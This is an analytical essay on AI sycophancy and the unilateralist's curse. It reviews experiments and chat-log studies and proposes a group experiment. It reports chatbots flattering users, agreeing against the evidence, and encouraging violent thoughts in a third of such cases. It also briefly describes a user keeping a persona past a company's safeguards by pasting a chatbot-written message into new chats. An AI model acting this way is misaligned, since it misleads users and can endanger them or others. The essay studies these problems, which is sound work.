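Naveed and Fain created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, and gave the ordinary version no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version could still offer gentle criticism, while the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent.

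Each participant used one version to discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Their confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.382 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions (p = 0.298). The study had no comparison group without a chat, so the conversations may not have caused the rise. Participants might have become surer just by putting their reasons into words.

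The averages don't show that people became less confident more often with some versions than with others. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one. The figures for the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions were 7.0 and 9.7 per cent, so sycophancy alone doesn't explain the pattern. Each version had roughly 150 discussions, so the largest difference is between about twenty cases and about five. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

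These losses of confidence matter for the unilateralist's curse because one might stop the person who was about to act. In the earlier example of four people and a step worth −1, the chance that someone acts is 0.50 without advice. If everyone who would have acted holds back when the conversation lowers their confidence, the chance falls to 0.44 with the objective version and 0.49 with the ordinary one. Even on this generous assumption, the objective version prevents few harmful steps.

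In a companion study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added the most words on average, but their final emails were not significantly better or worse than the others'.

### Whether confidence erodes the caution margin

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became more certain of their final choices even as those choices converged. On tasks with a correct answer, their certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. Their errors fell by 0.12, so they had some reason to feel more certain. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, certainty rose by 0.17, but the evidence that accuracy improved was weaker. Errors fell by 0.10 in the simplest comparison and by 0.04 after adjustment for differences between tasks and people, and the adjusted figure is statistically indistinguishable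 from zero. On tasks without a correct answer, certainty rose by 0.12 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.19 with the more sycophantic one.

The danger of extra confidence depends on whether people's estimates have improved. Under the assumptions that gave four people a best action threshold of 1, reducing everyone's errors by 21 per cent lowers the best threshold to about 0.8. If people then lower their thresholds to match, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 9 to about 4.5 per cent. If they lower their thresholds to 0.8 without reducing their errors, the chance rises from 9 to 14 per cent.

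The experiment cannot show which of these would happen, because participants were deciding mostly for themselves and had no reason to keep a caution margin. The biologist could become surer that releasing the mosquitoes would do good and still wait because other biologists had not released any. But a more sycophantic adviser seems more likely than an ordinary one to reduce the margin, since it raised participants' certainty at least as much and there was less evidence that it improved their judgment.

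### From the average to the highest estimate

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite leanings by 21 per cent. The rough estimate given earlier assumes that it reduced everyone's errors by the same proportion, so their standard deviation in the four-person example falls from 1 to 0.79. A person still takes the harmful step only if they overestimate it by more than 1, which is now 1 / 0.79 = 1.27 standard deviations. The probability of such an error falls from 0.159 to 0.103, and the chance that at least one of the four acts is

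1 − (1 − 0.103)^4 ≈ 0.35,

compared with 0.50 without advice. With twenty people, the chance falls only from 0.97 to 0.89.

However, the gap between two groups' averages can shrink while the highest individual estimate rises. Suppose eight people are considering a step, and each will act if they value it above 1. Four supporters value it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.5. The four opponents value it at −1 on average, so the gap is 1.5 and nobody acts. After talking to an adviser, the first three supporters lower their estimates to −0.3, −0.1 and 0, but the fourth raises theirs to 1.2. The supporters' average falls to 0.2, and if the opponents' average stays the same, the gap falls to 1.2. By the measure in the experiment, the adviser has brought the two sides a fifth closer together, but one person now acts because their estimate has passed the threshold.

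Conlon and Schwardmann's design makes it hard to tell whether this happened. Before the chat, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in but did not give a number. Someone who barely favoured sending a stranger more money therefore counted the same as someone determined to send all of it. Hewitt and colleagues measured the standard deviation of individual opinions, which rose slightly after people discussed public policy with a chatbot, but this does not show how high the highest estimate was.

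The average can hide very different reactions, as it can with the weight people give to advice. If each person had a 21 per cent chance of accepting accurate advice in full and otherwise ignored it, the chance that one of the four people acts would be 0.41, not 0.35.

### How the most optimistic person may differ

People who rarely use AI gained less from the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The gap between opposite leanings shrank by 0.260 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.096 among the other 481 (p = 0.02 for the difference). If scatter fell in proportion, the chance that someone acts would be 0.33 in a group of four frequent users and 0.44 among four infrequent ones.

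Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that infrequent users expect too little flattery and so fail to discount it. But these participants also rated the chats as less useful, and may just have paid less attention to them. This second explanation better fits the results with the more sycophantic chatbot, which widened the gap by about 0.23 among frequent users and 0.06 among infrequent ones, compared with the ordinary chatbot. If infrequent users had taken flattery at face value, they should have reacted at least as strongly as frequent users. An optimist who rarely uses AI might therefore learn little from a good adviser, but also be less swayed by a flattering one.

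A second possible difference is how open a person sounds to disagreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately more than twice as often with users who seemed closed to it as with the most open ones. The rate for users in between was 16.6 per cent, close to that for the most open, so the effect came mainly from users who seemed unwilling to hear criticism. The pattern was almost the same after a long conversation with the same user. Human judges may encourage this pattern, because they also preferred validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

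These users were invented. In the model, the person with the highest estimate may just have been unlucky with the evidence and could welcome a correction. But someone who has already defended the plan against colleagues may well write a message like the ones that drew the most agreement.

An enthusiast can also keep asking. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, researchers found that changing the tone or the pronouns in an account of a personal conflict could reverse a model's moral judgment. Suppose each rewording of the biologist's question has a 20 per cent chance of drawing approval, independently of the others. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one approving answer is

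1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

Real answers from one model are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. The danger is that the biologist stops at the first approval, forgets the refusals, and treats that approval as an independent opinion.

Naveed and Fain's results suggest why an optimist might also switch to a more agreeable adviser. Participants rated the objective version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one. Participants had to stay with the version they received, but an optimist outside the experiment could switch.

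### Weeks of conversation

Dana Calacci, who helped study students' conversations over two weeks, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no such trend. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, a difference that could be due to chance. But a typical session lasted an hour and each task began a new subject, while the biologist might spend months discussing the same release.

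*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, whereas participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study exchanged about nine messages with their chatbot per decision. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Two felt they had to take their discoveries to authorities such as the media, security agencies or scientific institutions.

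More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. This category includes not only inappropriate agreement but also summarizing the user's words to show understanding, which the chatbots did in 36.3 per cent of their messages. They also sometimes explained away evidence against what a user believed. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only a sixth.

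One user kept an agreeable chatbot by asking it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasting that message into several new conversations. Someone set on a plan could similarly carry a chatbot's approval, and the arguments that produced it, into new conversations.

These logs can't show how often delusions occur or whether the chatbots caused them, and they include no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. An AI model labelled the messages and matched the majority of human raters on 78 per cent of a sample. Most of the chats used GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic than some later models.

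### Why an optimist might learn the most

In the model, accurate neutral advice most changes the beliefs of people with the largest errors, so a badly mistaken optimist has the most to gain from it. Some facts can be enough to end a plan. A biologist who learns that the engineered mosquitoes cannot survive the local winter may abandon the release, however much the adviser praises the plan.

The link between facts and convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations offers some support for this. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.09 standard deviations smaller for each additional checkable fact, and 0.60 smaller when the conversation included a number close to the correct answer. These are correlations, and the facts concerned small decisions, but the results suggest that a sycophantic adviser can still correct people when it has something definite to tell them.

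Another reason to expect improvement is that the most optimistic of the model's four people overestimates the step by about 1.03 on average, mainly because their evidence happened to be unusually favourable. If they examine fresh evidence without bias, their new estimate will on average be lower. An adviser that prompts a second look could therefore help the optimist most, unless it selects the new evidence to match the old opinion.

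Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that optimists may not respond unusually to an approving AI. The AI's effect hardly changed when the researchers accounted for participants' personality, demographic background and attitudes to AI. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible, which would make average results a better guide to the most optimistic person. But the traits they accounted for do not include how strongly someone already favours a particular plan.

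### An experiment that would decide

A direct test needs groups in which any member can cause a loss for everyone. For example, four people could share a simulated lake, and any one of them could release a new species of fish into it without the others' agreement. A computer model would determine in advance whether the release raises or lowers all four members' pay. Each member would read a different sample of evidence about the fish and estimate its effect on their pay in dollars. They would then receive advice and decide whether to release the fish, without knowing what the others had chosen.

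The researchers would randomly assign whole groups to one of four conditions. All the advisers would use the same underlying model and the same additional evidence.

| Condition | What the adviser knows about the user | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | Members reread their own evidence for as long as a chat would take |
| Neutral | Nothing | Assess the release |
| Sycophantic | The user's estimate | Support the user's view |
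| Personalized | A profile from earlier conversations, but not the estimate | Fit the answer to the user |

The main outcome would be the proportion of harmful releases that go ahead. The researchers would also need to include beneficial releases and count how many the groups missed, because otherwise an adviser that discouraged every release would get a perfect score. Before and after the advice, each member would state an estimate and the lowest estimate at which they would release the fish. This could distinguish an adviser that raises the highest estimate from one that reduces the caution margin. Adding participants who each have their own lake would show how much of the harm comes from having several people able to act.

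Harmful releases should be more common with sycophantic advice than without an adviser if the advice makes the most optimistic person more likely to act, but less common if it still brings people's judgments closer together. To test for shared optimism, the researchers could give the advisers misleadingly favourable evidence about some of the fish and compare how often groups release those fish.

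Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose the true rates of harmful releases were 0.35 with one adviser and 0.48 with another, as in the earlier illustration. The experiment would need about 220 groups per condition, each facing one harmful release, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. That is about 3,500 people for all four conditions, fewer than the 4,088 in Hewitt and colleagues' study. Fewer people would be needed if each group considered several releases.

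A single session would still not show how a determined user behaves. In a longer version, some groups could spend two weeks on one release and could reword their questions and switch advisers, while others would have to use the adviser they were assigned. If harmful releases were more common in the groups that could switch, the researchers could check whether the members who released the fish had searched longest for approval.

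Strangers with a few dollars at stake also lack the biologist's knowledge and reputation. Researchers could recruit specialists and ask them about completed but unpublished trials in their own field. Any one specialist in a group of four could commit a shared research fund to the treatment, and the fund would grow or shrink depending on the trial's result.
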